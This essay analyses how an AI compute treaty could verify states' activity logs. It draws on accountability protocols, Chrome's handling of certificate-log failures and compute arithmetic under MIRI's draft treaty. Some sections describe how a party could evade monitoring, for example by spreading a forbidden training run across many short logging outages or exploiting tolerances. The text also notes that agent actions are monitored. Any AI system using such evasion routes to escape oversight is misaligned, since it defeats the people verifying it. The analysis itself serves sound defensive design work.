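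Such protocols usually guarantee only that a transaction will go through eventually. A stalled transaction might still go through later, so nobody can say that the nodes have violated the guarantee. Lewis-Pye and colleagues therefore add a deadline. When enough honest nodes have not confirmed a transaction by then, their protocol produces a "certificate of guilt" made up of signed accusations from a majority of the nodes. It must be impossible to produce such a certificate against an honest node as long as the assumptions about the network and the number of dishonest nodes hold.

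The nodes continually broadcast signed copies of the messages they have received, which they use to decide whom to accuse. Suppose every message arrives within five seconds. If a node receives a proposal at noon and forwards it at once, every other node has it by five seconds past noon. Any node whose vote is still missing after it has had time to respond is at fault. This inference fails when the network is slow, and honest nodes may then accuse one another. Afterwards they can't tell which periods were slow.

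Counting accusations over many periods overcomes this. Say the network is unreliable in at most three periods out of ten. Honest nodes form a majority and don't blame one another in the seven reliable periods, so a majority can blame an honest node in at most three. A node that a majority blames in six periods must therefore be guilty. But if the network can be unreliable in five periods, a majority might blame an honest node in those five and a guilty node, for staying silent, in the other five, so both nodes would have the same count. Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that, for the protocols they consider, no method of accusation works if the network can be unreliable half the time or more.

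Guilty nodes can also take turns staying silent so that each remains below the threshold. The full procedure therefore compares the lists of blamed nodes from different periods and discards periods whose lists overlap too little with the others. If fewer than half the nodes are dishonest, at least one guilty node must then appear in the lists for more than half of the remaining periods.

The certificate needs an honest majority because the honest nodes must be able to produce it without help from the guilty ones. If half the nodes were dishonest and the other half could still convict them, the dishonest half could convict an honest node with the same number of accusations. Proof from conflicting signatures doesn't need an honest majority. Lewis-Pye and colleagues note that when dishonest nodes make honest ones accept different lists, two honest nodes can have enough evidence between them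 even if all the others are dishonest.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues find it plausible to assume that the internet is mostly reliable over windows of tens of hours. These certificates may take two more windows to produce after the deadline. With a 24-hour window, a transaction submitted at noon on Monday would be overdue at noon on Tuesday, and the certificate might not exist until noon on Thursday.

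### Silence toward some recipients

A dishonest node can avoid these certificates by withholding its messages from a few nodes and behaving normally toward the rest. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective silence and proves a limit on what anyone else can find out about it.

Nodes S and T may report receiving nothing from node Q because Q is dishonest and withheld its messages, or because Q sent everything but S and T discarded it and are lying. If the three nodes otherwise behave the same way in both cases, every other node receives exactly the same messages. The other nodes can't observe the links between Q, S and T, so they can't work out who is lying, however much they communicate with the three. The proof also holds for a perfectly reliable network.

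More complaints help. If at most 20 nodes are dishonest, 20 complaints about Q could all be lies, but at least one of 21 must come from an honest node. If the network is also known to have delivered everything on time, 21 complaints prove that Q was silent. Cheng and colleagues show that no protocol is guaranteed to identify a silent node from fewer complaints, unless some nodes can observe links between others.

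In Vigil, each node signs a list of the votes it has received, and two nodes count as connected only if each confirms receiving the other's vote. The other nodes accuse any node with too few connections. A node that claims to have received a vote may have to produce it with the sender's signature. A claim that no vote arrived can't be tested this way, because a node can't be expected to produce a message it says it never received.

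When a network loses messages, a low threshold for accusations can lead nodes to falsely accuse honest ones. Cheng and colleagues simulated 61 nodes, 20 of them dishonest, on a network that dropped 2% of messages. With a threshold of 21 accusations, the nodes falsely accused 91.2% of the honest ones. With a majority threshold of 31, they falsely accused 0.002%, or two cases out of 82,000.

A rough calculation explains the first figure. If the 20 dishonest nodes accuse everybody, as they did in the tests on real networks, a single honest accuser is enough to reach 21. In each round of voting, three messages must get through between the accused node and each of its 40 honest peers: the node's vote, the node's list, and the peer's vote. The chance that at least one of those 120 messages is lost is 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%. Under the majority rule, 11 honest peers would have to make the same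 mistake at once.

Even a majority of nodes can make false accusations when the network loses too many messages. In simulations, the majority rule falsely accused 46.5% of honest nodes when 5% of messages disappeared, and all of them when 10% did. Vigil therefore combines accusations from many periods to convince outsiders. Like the protocol of Lewis-Pye and colleagues, it needs the network to be reliable more than half the time. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 46 nodes in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo, on links that lost 3.9% of messages on average. They convicted no honest node as long as a conviction required majority accusations in more than 16% of the periods.

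A node can ignore some peers without being accused. In one example with 31 nodes, Vigil's settings allow a node to ignore ten honest peers indefinitely. The other nodes accuse it only if it ignores an eleventh, and meanwhile they have to forward whatever the ten are missing.

### Two rival states and one log

The error rates do not apply to a treaty. Vigil's nodes have seconds to deliver a message, whereas a party with a checkpoint due by noon can resend a lost one all morning. Random message loss would therefore rarely matter, and the serious risks would be a long power cut or a blocked connection, which affect many messages at once. The argument about Q, S and T still applies because it does not depend on the network's speed or quality.

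Suppose State A must send State B a checkpoint by noon on Tuesday. B says nothing came, while A says it sent the checkpoint and B is lying. A could have signed a checkpoint on Wednesday and dated it Tuesday, and B could have deleted the message before showing its empty inbox, so an arbitrator sees the same evidence whichever state is lying. Requiring an honest majority doesn't help, because a majority of two states is both of them, and this dispute wouldn't arise if both were honest.

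Signed receipts help A whenever B cooperates. If B signs for Tuesday's checkpoint, B can't later claim that the checkpoint never came. PeerReview uses acknowledgments this way for every message. But B can refuse to sign, and then the two states have the same dispute about the receipt.

Sending each checkpoint over several routes makes accidental loss a less plausible explanation for a missing one. If A uses three connections that fail independently, each down 1% of the time, all three are down at once only one millionth of the time. The failures might not be independent, though, since one power cut could disable every connection that starts in the same building. Extra routes also don't prevent a recipient from lying about whether a checkpoint arrived.

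Neutral witnesses can settle a dispute between the two states over whether a checkpoint was delivered. Suppose the five designated recipients are neutral witnesses, and three signed receipts count as delivery. Two dishonest witnesses can't put an honest party in breach, because the other three will sign. They also can't cover for a party that sent nothing, because they need a third signature. A party with two accomplices could collect three receipts by delivering the checkpoint to one honest witness, but that witness would then have the checkpoint and could pass it on. The scheme can tolerate only two failures of any kind. If two witnesses lie while a third has lost its connection, an honest party has only two receipts and is in breach.

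The choice of witnesses therefore matters more than their number. Cheng and colleagues assume that the same nodes are dishonest throughout, but a powerful state could pressure a witness years after the treaty was signed. Seven witnesses with a threshold of four would tolerate three failures, but that margin would not be enough if one government had influence over four of them.

Timed challenges limit how long a dispute can last. Half an hour after a missed checkpoint, the witnesses could publish a random number and give the party until 6 p.m. to return its newest checkpoint with a signature that covers the number. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the party must have signed after the challenge was published and no later than the time on the witnesses' receipts. An honest party whose message got lost can send the checkpoint again the same day. B also gains nothing by denying that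 it received A's checkpoint, because A can give the checkpoint to the witnesses, who forward it to B.

The party might say that it never saw the challenge, so its main duty should follow a fixed schedule. With a daily checkpoint, for example, A must produce the checkpoint by noon whether or not anybody asks. Challenges are then mainly useful for refused records, where the party has signed a checkpoint and somebody has to request the records that the checkpoint covers.

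The two states could also get around Vigil's limit, which assumes that nobody can observe the link between two other parties. Cheng and colleagues point out that trusted relays or devices with verifiable measurements would do this. For example, both states might build and inspect a sealed relay that records every checkpoint passing from A to B. B could then no longer deny receiving a recorded checkpoint, although the dispute would return whenever the relay broke down.

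Together, these measures can establish that a checkpoint did not reach three of five witnesses by noon and that the party did not answer by 6 p.m., but not why. A government that had ordered its engineers to publish nothing would leave the same evidence as one whose capital had lost electricity.

### Making silence the breach

A treaty can avoid the question of motive by making a missed delivery itself a breach. Inspectors would then only have to show that three witnesses did not have the checkpoint at noon. Haeberlen and colleagues make a similar point about shared storage in PeerReview. If the rules set a minimum contribution of space, a detector can expose any member who falls short, but if they allow any amount, including none, nobody can prove that a member who contributes nothing has broken them.

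Some blockchains already treat provable cheating and absence as separate offenses. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys Tendermint, a consensus protocol whose voting members, called validators, put down a deposit. A validator that signs two conflicting votes loses part of its deposit, and the two signatures prove the offense. For absence, the Cosmos SDK, a widely used toolkit for building such blockchains, requires validators to have signed a minimum share of recent blocks. A validator that falls short is removed for a set period and may lose some of its deposit, and nobody has to show whether its operator was lazy, hostile or offline. Ethereum similarly reduces the deposits of validators that stop taking part.

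This simplicity disadvantages honest participants. A party that delivers its daily checkpoint on time 99.5% of the time will miss almost two a year on average, and if the failures are independent, it has only a 16% chance of a year without a breach. If every breach led to sanctions, nearly every honest party would face them eventually. Such a treaty must therefore tolerate some missed checkpoints, and a cheating party can use the same tolerance.

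Honest parties also depend on whoever records attendance. In Tendermint, the validator that proposes the next block chooses which signatures from the previous block to list, as long as they represent more than two-thirds of the voting power. It can leave out a validator that signed on time, which then appears to have been absent. Validators wait briefly before starting the next block so that late signatures can still count, but this slows the whole chain. Under a treaty, the rule of three receipts out of five protects a party if one or two witnesses deliberately leave it out.

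A rival might also cause the missed deadline it complains about. Heavy download traffic disrupted DigiCert's Yeti2018 log, and a hostile state could send far more traffic to a party's servers shortly before noon. Private connections to the witnesses would make such an attack harder. If it succeeds anyway, the attacked party is in breach and may be unable to prove who attacked it.

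## How browsers treat late and silent certificate logs

Browser makers have decided for about ten years which missed deadlines to forgive. Their main sanction is disqualification, in which the browser stops accepting a log's promises, either altogether or from a given date. Google's Chrome team publishes its rules and discusses failures on an open mailing list, so anyone can compare the rules with how it treated the logs that broke them.

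### The written rules

Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, summarizes Chrome's requirements as 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% communication". A correct log supplies valid proofs, never serves contradictory data, and adds every certificate within the maximum merge delay. Formally, a log may be unreachable 1% of the time but may not add any certificate late. Communication means that log operators tell Chrome's team about maintenance and downtime and report on incidents.

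At the time of the Yeti dispute, Chrome measured availability only on the server function that returns checkpoints. *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) extended the rule to all but one of the functions that RFC 6962 defines, including those that accept certificates and return entries. A log is out of compliance if the availability of any of these functions falls below 99%. The change took effect on March 31, 2024, and Chrome calculates the percentage over 90 days (Ibarra Lopez, 2023, *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome coming into effect*).

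A log can be down for 1% of 90 days, or 21.6 hours, either in one long outage or for about 14 minutes every day. Chrome planned to send most functions a request about every three minutes, or some 43,000 requests per function in 90 days, so about 430 of them could fail and the log would still comply. If a log refused to serve only one batch of entries among many thousands, as in Cohn's scenario, its failure rate would hardly change.

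Several logs were below 99% when Ibarra Lopez announced the date. Chrome said it would take no action against them as long as their figures did not get worse, but it held new logs to the full standard from the start.

Ryan Sleevi, who was responsible for Chrome's log policy in 2016, explained in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016) why it limits downtime. The team feared that operators would run logs as carelessly as certificate authorities ran some of their other online services. It also saw that an operator could use downtime to hide mistakes. Sleevi called the 1% downtime allowance relatively generous.

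Apple runs a separate program with similar limits. It requires 99% uptime by its own measurements, but its rules do not specify the period over which it measures. It allows a merge delay of up to 24 hours for older types of log and up to one minute for newer ones. Apple can also retire a log at its discretion, even if Chrome has excused the operator's failure.

The rules are less clear about how serious a breach has to be. According to Google Chrome's guide to log states, Chrome retires a log for "serious or sustained" violations, and treats these as the highest possible severity because it can't tell intentional violations from accidental ones. An operator therefore can't prevent a log's retirement by proving good faith, but Chrome still has to decide which violations are serious. *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced on October 3, 2025, that the policy now explained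 how the team assesses an incident's severity and how it is likely to respond. The change applied only to later incidents. Under the policy, Google also expects operators to watch for conditions that could lead to a violation, and the team considers the operator's response before it acts.

### What disqualification does to existing promises

A browser that rejected every promise from a failed log would break websites whose operators had done nothing wrong. Chrome avoids most of this damage by assigning each log a state.

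| State | What it means | Promises the log has already issued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending | Chrome is testing the log | Do not count |
| Qualified | Chrome has accepted the log, but some older copies of the browser don't know it yet | Count in browsers that know the log |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces logging knows the log | Count |
| Read-only | The operator has asked to stop accepting certificates | Count |
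| Retired | Chrome no longer relies on the log for new promises | Count under conditions |
| Rejected | All the log's certificates have expired, or it failed Chrome's initial testing | Do not count |

A retired log's promise still counts if it is embedded in the certificate and dates from before the retirement, but at least one other promise must come from a log that is qualified, usable or read-only when the browser checks. Sleevi argued in 2016 that this second promise provides a trustworthy date, since a disqualified log's promises might be backdated.

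The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two promises for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. Each promise must come from a different log, and the logs must have at least two operators between them. For example, a 90-day certificate might carry one promise from a DigiCert log and one from a Google log. If Chrome retires the DigiCert log, the certificate keeps working because the Google log is still in good standing, but if Chrome retires both, the certificate fails even though both logs included it as promised.

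Chrome has had to undo log retirements at least once. *Temporary rollback of recent Google log retirements* announced that Chrome would temporarily accept some retired Google logs again, for the sake of certificates that already contained those logs' promises. Chrome still expected to retire the logs soon and told affected sites to replace their certificates as quickly as possible. Its system of log states had no way to reverse a retirement, and Chrome warned that other people's software might not handle a reversal.

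### Aviator, October 2016

Aviator was one of Google's logs. On October 16, 2016, a few high-volume clients, without malicious intent, submitted certificates faster than Aviator could process them, and its protection against flooding did not switch on when expected. The merge delay was normally about 1.5 hours. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reports that it rose to 26.2 hours, 2.2 hours over the limit. About 182,500 certificates entered the tree late, based on the position numbers in Hadfield's report.

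Google's automated monitoring detected the problem. Engineers stopped accepting certificates for up to 4.75 hours to clear the backlog but did not announce this at the time. Hadfield told the mailing list about the problem the next day and posted the full report four days later.

Sleevi then asked the list whether Chrome should drop the log. The delay had given anyone hiding a wrongly issued certificate only 2.2 extra hours. By comparison, after an authority revoked a certificate, the website could go on presenting an old confirmation of its validity for about three and a half days.

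Tom Ritter proposed giving a log two or three chances if it falls behind and then catches up, but none if a bug leaves certificates out until someone happens to notice. Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Comodo feared that dropping the Aviator log would discourage other organizations from running logs.

Ben Laurie objected that nobody could comply with the policy in every situation. If someone submits valid certificates as fast as possible, a log must either fall behind or reject some, and he counted both as violations. Sleevi replied that a log may reject submissions as long as its total downtime stays within 1%. But he also pointed out that the holder of a subordinate authority's certificate could generate 40 million certificates offline and submit them all at once. A treaty could face a similar problem if a customer renting chips started millions of tiny jobs, each of which needed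 a record.

Matt Palmer, who was trying to raise money for independent logs, thought Chrome should enforce the rules equally against every operator. Potential backers already told him that Certificate Transparency was "just a Google thing", and he expected even the appearance of leniency toward a Google log to make fundraising harder. Peter Bowen added that Google should meet a higher standard than everyone else because it employed some of the best engineers in the industry.

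On November 14, Chrome decided not to disqualify Aviator. Sleevi wrote that one missed merge delay was not an immediate security concern unless it came with other incidents or happened again. He added that a zero-tolerance policy would add more risk for log operators than value for users. Google's log team still agreed to close Aviator to new certificates to answer the charge of favoritism.

*Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (Sleevi, 2016) set December 1 as Aviator's closing date and confirmed that existing promises would still count. Under Paul's (2016) timetable, Aviator would stop accepting certificates around noon on November 29 but keep signing checkpoints for another 24 hours, so that a full merge delay passed after its last promise and no promise was left outstanding. Google would then publish the final checkpoint. If a promised certificate was missing from the final tree, Chrome would treat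 this like a conflicting view of the log and disqualify Aviator at once.

### DigiCert, March 2025

DigiCert divides its logs into shards, each of which accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period. In March 2025, three of its 2025 shards (Nessie2025, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1) failed because submissions had risen sharply and the databases could not keep up. For example, DigiCert had configured Nessie's storage for 10,000 operations a second, but it needed at least 20,000.

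Google noticed the missed deadlines first and emailed DigiCert late on March 17. The message took 19 hours to reach the engineers who ran the servers. They replied that evening that they had seen no major problem, and over the next week they repeatedly restarted the servers, which kept crashing. DigiCert's own monitoring sent warnings from March 20 to March 30, but nobody acted on them. The company later blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear responsibility.

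On March 25, eight days after Google's email, Blevins first told the mailing list about the trouble (*DigiCert working to address log issues*, 2025). Two days later, Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's team asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates at the Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 logs, because Chrome's auditing regularly found unfulfilled promises to add certificates to them. DigiCert's engineers then found that some entries in the Nessie log's database were still missing from its tree after several days.

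DigiCert recommended retiring Nessie2025, and DeBlasio agreed to prepare the announcement. According to its report, DigiCert also accepted Google's request to retire the other two shards after they missed their deadlines by several days.

Devon O'Brien of Chrome's team thanked DigiCert for the detailed report but listed several preventable failures. He wanted operators to confirm or refute a reported problem quickly, with evidence, instead of passing the report around the company for days. He also advised them to stop accepting new certificates as soon as they detect or expect a violation, since a temporary closure is much less harmful than more severe failures. Jeremy Rowley, who had been answering for DigiCert's logs since at least 2018, said this advice was new to him. A treaty should therefore state such a duty explicitly, because even an experienced operator may not think of it.

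A fourth shard, Yeti2025, was still working, but it held 1.25 billion entries, more than DigiCert had ever tested its software to handle. Blevins suggested shutting it down before it failed as Nessie had. DeBlasio agreed in principle but hoped to wait until July 1. Without Yeti2025, DigiCert would have had no log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year, and Chrome needed around 100 days to test and distribute a new one. Chrome later retired Yeti2025 (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

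### TrustAsia, July 2025

Andrew Ayer, an outside observer, discovered the next failure. On July 15, Beijing time, he told the certificate authority TrustAsia that two of its logs were running more than 24 hours behind (Ayer, 2025, *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations*). For CT2025A, he cited an entry at position 115,911,249, timestamped 05:02 UTC on July 13, and a checkpoint timestamped 00:58 on July 15 that covered only the first 115,908,250 entries. The entry was therefore still missing about 44 hours after the log had accepted it, or 20 hours past the 24-hour limit.

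TrustAsia stopped accepting certificates 15 minutes after it received his email. Chrome's monitoring had also found certificates missing from both logs, and all of those were in the tree by the following night, Beijing time.

TrustAsia blamed a surge in submissions and downloads that had begun on July 8. Its database first ran short of processing power, and later its disks were too slow. The backlog had been growing since July 11. TrustAsia measured merge delays, but the measurements stopped updating under heavy load. Its other alarms checked whether the logs were still adding certificates, and the logs were, but too slowly. Afterwards TrustAsia added an alarm for the size of the backlog and a mechanism that closes the log automatically when the backlog grows too large.

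The logs accepted no new certificates for about four hours on July 8 and nearly 11 hours on July 15. These closures used about 15 of the 21.6 hours of downtime that Chrome allows in 90 days. TrustAsia thus cleared the backlog by using some of its downtime allowance, much as Sleevi had suggested to Laurie in 2016. Chrome's team thanked the company for its report and fixes and announced no sanction in the discussion.

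### Which failures logs survive

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer later counted certificate log failures from 2016 to October 2025. The table gives the totals, with failures that ended a log in the "fatal" column.

| Failure | Fatal | Nonfatal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised certificate never entered the tree | 6 | 0 |
| Certificates entered the tree late | 0 | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 3 | 2 |
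| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 0 |
| Lost data | 1 | 0 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 0 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 7 |

In the few cases here, browsers seem to have enforced deadlines less strictly than the written rules imply. They kept trusting all five logs or groups of logs that were only late, but withdrew trust in all six cases of missing certificates. A late log can still publish what it committed to publish, unless it has lost the only copy of a certificate. Long outages led to a loss of trust in some cases but not in others.

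Aviator fits the "nonfatal" label only in a narrow sense. Ayer's slides do not name the late logs, but Aviator is presumably the one he dates to 2016. Chrome never disqualified Aviator and continued to honor its promises, so certificates already in the log kept working. But the log stopped accepting new certificates from certificate authorities about six weeks after the incident.

Ayer lists no log that was retired for publishing late, but DigiCert's report implies that Chrome retired Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 for missing deadlines. Ayer may have counted them under outages, because he mentions one in 2025 that lasted several days and affected two logs. Either way, his table doesn't give a treaty negotiator good reason to conclude that browsers accept any delay as long as the records are eventually published.

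How an operator responds also seems to matter. Google reported Aviator's trouble within a day and had already closed the log for several hours to reduce the backlog. TrustAsia closed its logs within minutes and soon included the missing certificates. DigiCert took more than a week to say anything in public, and meanwhile its logs kept issuing inclusion promises that it couldn't meet. But its technical failure was also worse than the other two, so three cases aren't enough to tell how much its slow response affected the outcome.

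Acer says Chrome's team aims to respond to an incident within 24 hours and checks the likely impact of removing a log before retiring it. This check makes sense for a browser, but it gives important logs some protection, as DeBlasio's wish to keep Yeti2025 until July showed. Under a treaty, the parties with the most computing power would be the hardest to penalize for the same reason.

Ayer attributes none of the 23 failures to an operator deliberately withholding certificates. He blames six on logs that promise to include a certificate before they have added it to the tree, and suspects the same cause in four more that nobody has fully explained. Another six came from storing the log in an unsuitable kind of database. Two were due to cosmic rays, which can change data in a computer's memory. Ayer estimates that better designs would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the failures. His tally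 is therefore good evidence of how often honest operators fail, but almost no evidence of how a browser would handle a dishonest one.

### When the log keeper is a state

Retiring a certificate log usually causes little disruption on the web. Existing certificates have promises from other logs, and certificate authorities can submit new ones elsewhere. Once an operator has frozen a log, anyone can copy it and supply proofs from the copy, as Sleevi noted about Aviator.

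A data center's activity log has no such substitute. If the other treaty members reject it, they know less than before, and if the party stops delivering records, nobody else can write them.

Stopping new submissions would not help a data center in the same way. When TrustAsia closed its logs for 11 hours, certificate authorities could use other logs. A data center that stopped accepting records for that long would also have to stop its chips, or it would leave a gap in its records.

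Browser makers can also act alone. Chrome's team doesn't have to prove intent, win a vote or persuade the operator, and its decision reaches users through an updated list that Google publishes every day. No institution has such power over a state. Other governments would have to agree on a response and accept its consequences, and the accused state could retaliate or leave the treaty. They would probably also face Palmer's complaint about favoritism whenever they forgave an ally. Google could answer that complaint by closing Aviator, since it had other logs, but a state could hardly close its main data center to show the rules were fair.

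Certificate logs and treaty logs differ most in what the log keeper stands to gain from delay. A certificate log operator normally gains nothing by publishing late, unless it is also a certificate authority, as DigiCert and TrustAsia are, and wants to hide a certificate that it should not have issued. Chrome limits this danger by requiring promises from two operators, so the certificate should also appear in a log that the culprit does not control. A state under a treaty might keep the only log and want several weeks of silence to finish a forbidden training run.

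Chrome's leniency toward first offenses would help a state that planned to break the rules only once. During the Aviator debate, Sleevi said that the longer a log has operated, the easier it is to judge whether a violation was an exception. That is reasonable for accidents, which tend to recur if an operator is careless. But a state could publish on time for three years before deliberately breaking the rules.

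Outside scrutiny would also be weaker. Ayer could catch TrustAsia because anyone may download a certificate log. If only the treaty secretariat could read the activity logs, it would have to check them itself, and a mistake in its software might go unnoticed. States would hesitate to explain their failures as openly as companies do. DigiCert published its server types, storage speeds, submission volumes and weaknesses in staff training, but a government might regard the same facts about its largest data center as military secrets.

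Some of the browsers' experience with certificate logs should apply to treaty logs, since a state's servers fail for the same technical reasons as a company's. At both DigiCert and TrustAsia, someone outside the company noticed the missed deadlines before its own staff acted. A treaty body should therefore measure delays itself rather than wait for the party to report them. It should also expect an honest party to say at first that nothing is wrong, as DigiCert's engineers did.

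Retirement would be a poor model for a treaty penalty. Chrome no longer expects a retired log to operate, and encourages the operator to shut it down and delete the signing key. A state that wanted to stop publishing would welcome those terms. Aviator's closure is a better model, because the log was no longer allowed to issue new promises but still had to serve its old records consistently. A treaty could similarly forbid a party from starting new large training runs while requiring it to keep publishing its log.

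## How much AI work fits into a gap

Chrome's 99% uptime rule lets a certificate log be unavailable for 21.6 hours in any 90 days. On the web, this usually means someone learns about a certificate a day late. A large data center could train several AI models in the same time, so a treaty has to base its deadlines and tolerances on what a party could do unseen during a gap.

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The number that fits into a gap is:

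computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a job achieves only a share of a chip's maximum speed, called its utilization. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, one H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, and 100,000 of them perform about 4×10^19.

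The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, has published a draft treaty with numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a party to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and to get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses.

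A data center with 100,000 H100s reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 4 minutes and 10^24 in about 7 hours. In 21.6 hours it performs 3.1×10^24 FLOP, enough for three prohibited runs of 10^24 FLOP each or 31 rounds of further training at the 10^23 limit. It is also enough for one run the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues.

The 4-minute figure is too short for a single run, because training proceeds in steps that depend on one another and a small job therefore can't use 100,000 chips efficiently. The data center could still run many small jobs side by side. The assumption of 40% utilization may also be too cautious. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and 8-bit numbers, which H100s process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. On those assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes under 3 hours, and nearly eight prohibited runs fit into 21.6 hours.

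The party can also spread the work across many short outages, because a training job can save its state, stop, and resume later. If the data center logs nothing for 14.4 minutes a day, which is also 1% of the time, the party can complete a prohibited run in 29 days. A limit on the length of each outage would not prevent this, so the treaty has to limit total outage time.

### Tolerance by facility size

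The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume a higher speed.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 21.6 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
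| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5×10^20 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 3.1×10^22 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 3.1×10^23 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3.1×10^24 |

A 1% tolerance allows a negligible amount of unrecorded work with 16 chips, but too much with 100,000 for it to be a useful safeguard. A tolerance set in chip-hours would allow the same amount at either size. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. Suppose a treaty allows 70,000 unverified chip-hours every 90 days, about a tenth of a prohibited run. A data center with 1,000 chips could then lose its records for 70 hours in that period, but one with 100,000 chips could lose them for only 42 minutes.

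The allowance should apply to the party as a whole rather than to each data center. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. If twenty data centers each had an allowance of 70,000 chip-hours, together they would have enough for two prohibited runs. The allowance also can't reset every quarter, because a party that used all of it each time would have enough for a prohibited run after two and a half years. Inspectors would need to keep a running total across quarters.

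A large country may be unable to stay within this allowance even if nobody tampers with its equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, including 1.12 million attributed to China. A country with a million H100s would use up 70,000 chip-hours in about 4 minutes if all its recorders failed together. To stay within the allowance, it would need trustworthy records for 99.997% of its chips' time.

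A treaty with a higher threshold could tolerate longer gaps. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach it, so a 21.6-hour gap would cover only 3% of a run. Baker and colleagues focus on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a treaty limited to such work could tolerate a day-long gap in the logs.

Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an allowance of 70,000 chip-hours would have to shrink to about 23,000 after a year to remain equally strict. Their draft restricts research on algorithms partly to slow this down. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds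 immediately, for up to 30 days, in response to a security risk. A treaty should therefore define the tolerance as a fraction of the threshold, so that both change together.

### Research by AI agents

These figures are a poor guide to what AI agents could do in a gap. Agents run on existing models, and running a model does not count toward the training thresholds. But agents could spend the gap designing a better training method, which is research the draft restricts.

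In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its use of AI agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. In 21.6 hours, that many agents would work 648,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 324 years to work as many hours, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Anthropic also analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August, or about 29 million every 21.6 hours if they were spread evenly over the month.

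It is hard to say how much forbidden research could fit into a gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. METR measures a task by how long a skilled person would need, so the figure does not show how long the model takes. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, and Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company derived the percentage from Slack messages and other internal records, so it is only a rough guide.

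Scher and colleagues based their draft on the view that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously contribute much to AI research. That view now looks dated. They also warned that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

A treaty can't set a safe number of agent-hours as it can for chip-hours, because a single discovery may matter more than months of routine work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If agents found an equally large improvement during a gap, a party could use 1.4×10^23 FLOP to train a model that now takes 10^24. That run would be below the banned level, though inspectors would still have to approve it.

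A safer rule would stop agents whenever the recorder stops. Anthropic already passes every action by agents on its platform through monitoring software before the action takes place. A treaty could require similar software to record each action first and block any action it can't record. A recording gap would then contain no agent work, at least on the machines that the software controls. The party might still publish the records late.

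### Publication, review and response

Outsiders can prevent a violation only if they find out and act before it is complete. Measured from the start of the forbidden work, the condition is:

publication time + review time + response time < time needed for the violation

A daily deadline is too long for a data center with 100,000 chips. If a party starts a prohibited run just after the noon deadline on Monday, no record is overdue until noon on Tuesday. By then the chips could have performed 3.5×10^24 operations. Even a one-hour deadline allows 1.4×10^23 operations, which is more than the limit for further training of an existing model.

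Review also takes time, because inspectors may need to re-run part of a training job or read what agents did. At Anthropic, automated systems flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and pass about 50 to people. A treaty body that received agent records every hour would need similar automation to keep up.

The response stage probably takes the longest. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that hears of a concern has 36 hours to acknowledge it and 5 days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. If review takes no time and the Council decides at once, inspectors could enter up to 168 hours after the forbidden work began with a daily publication deadline. An hourly deadline would shorten that to 145 hours, only 14% sooner. In either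 case, 100,000 chips could have completed about 20 prohibited runs by then.

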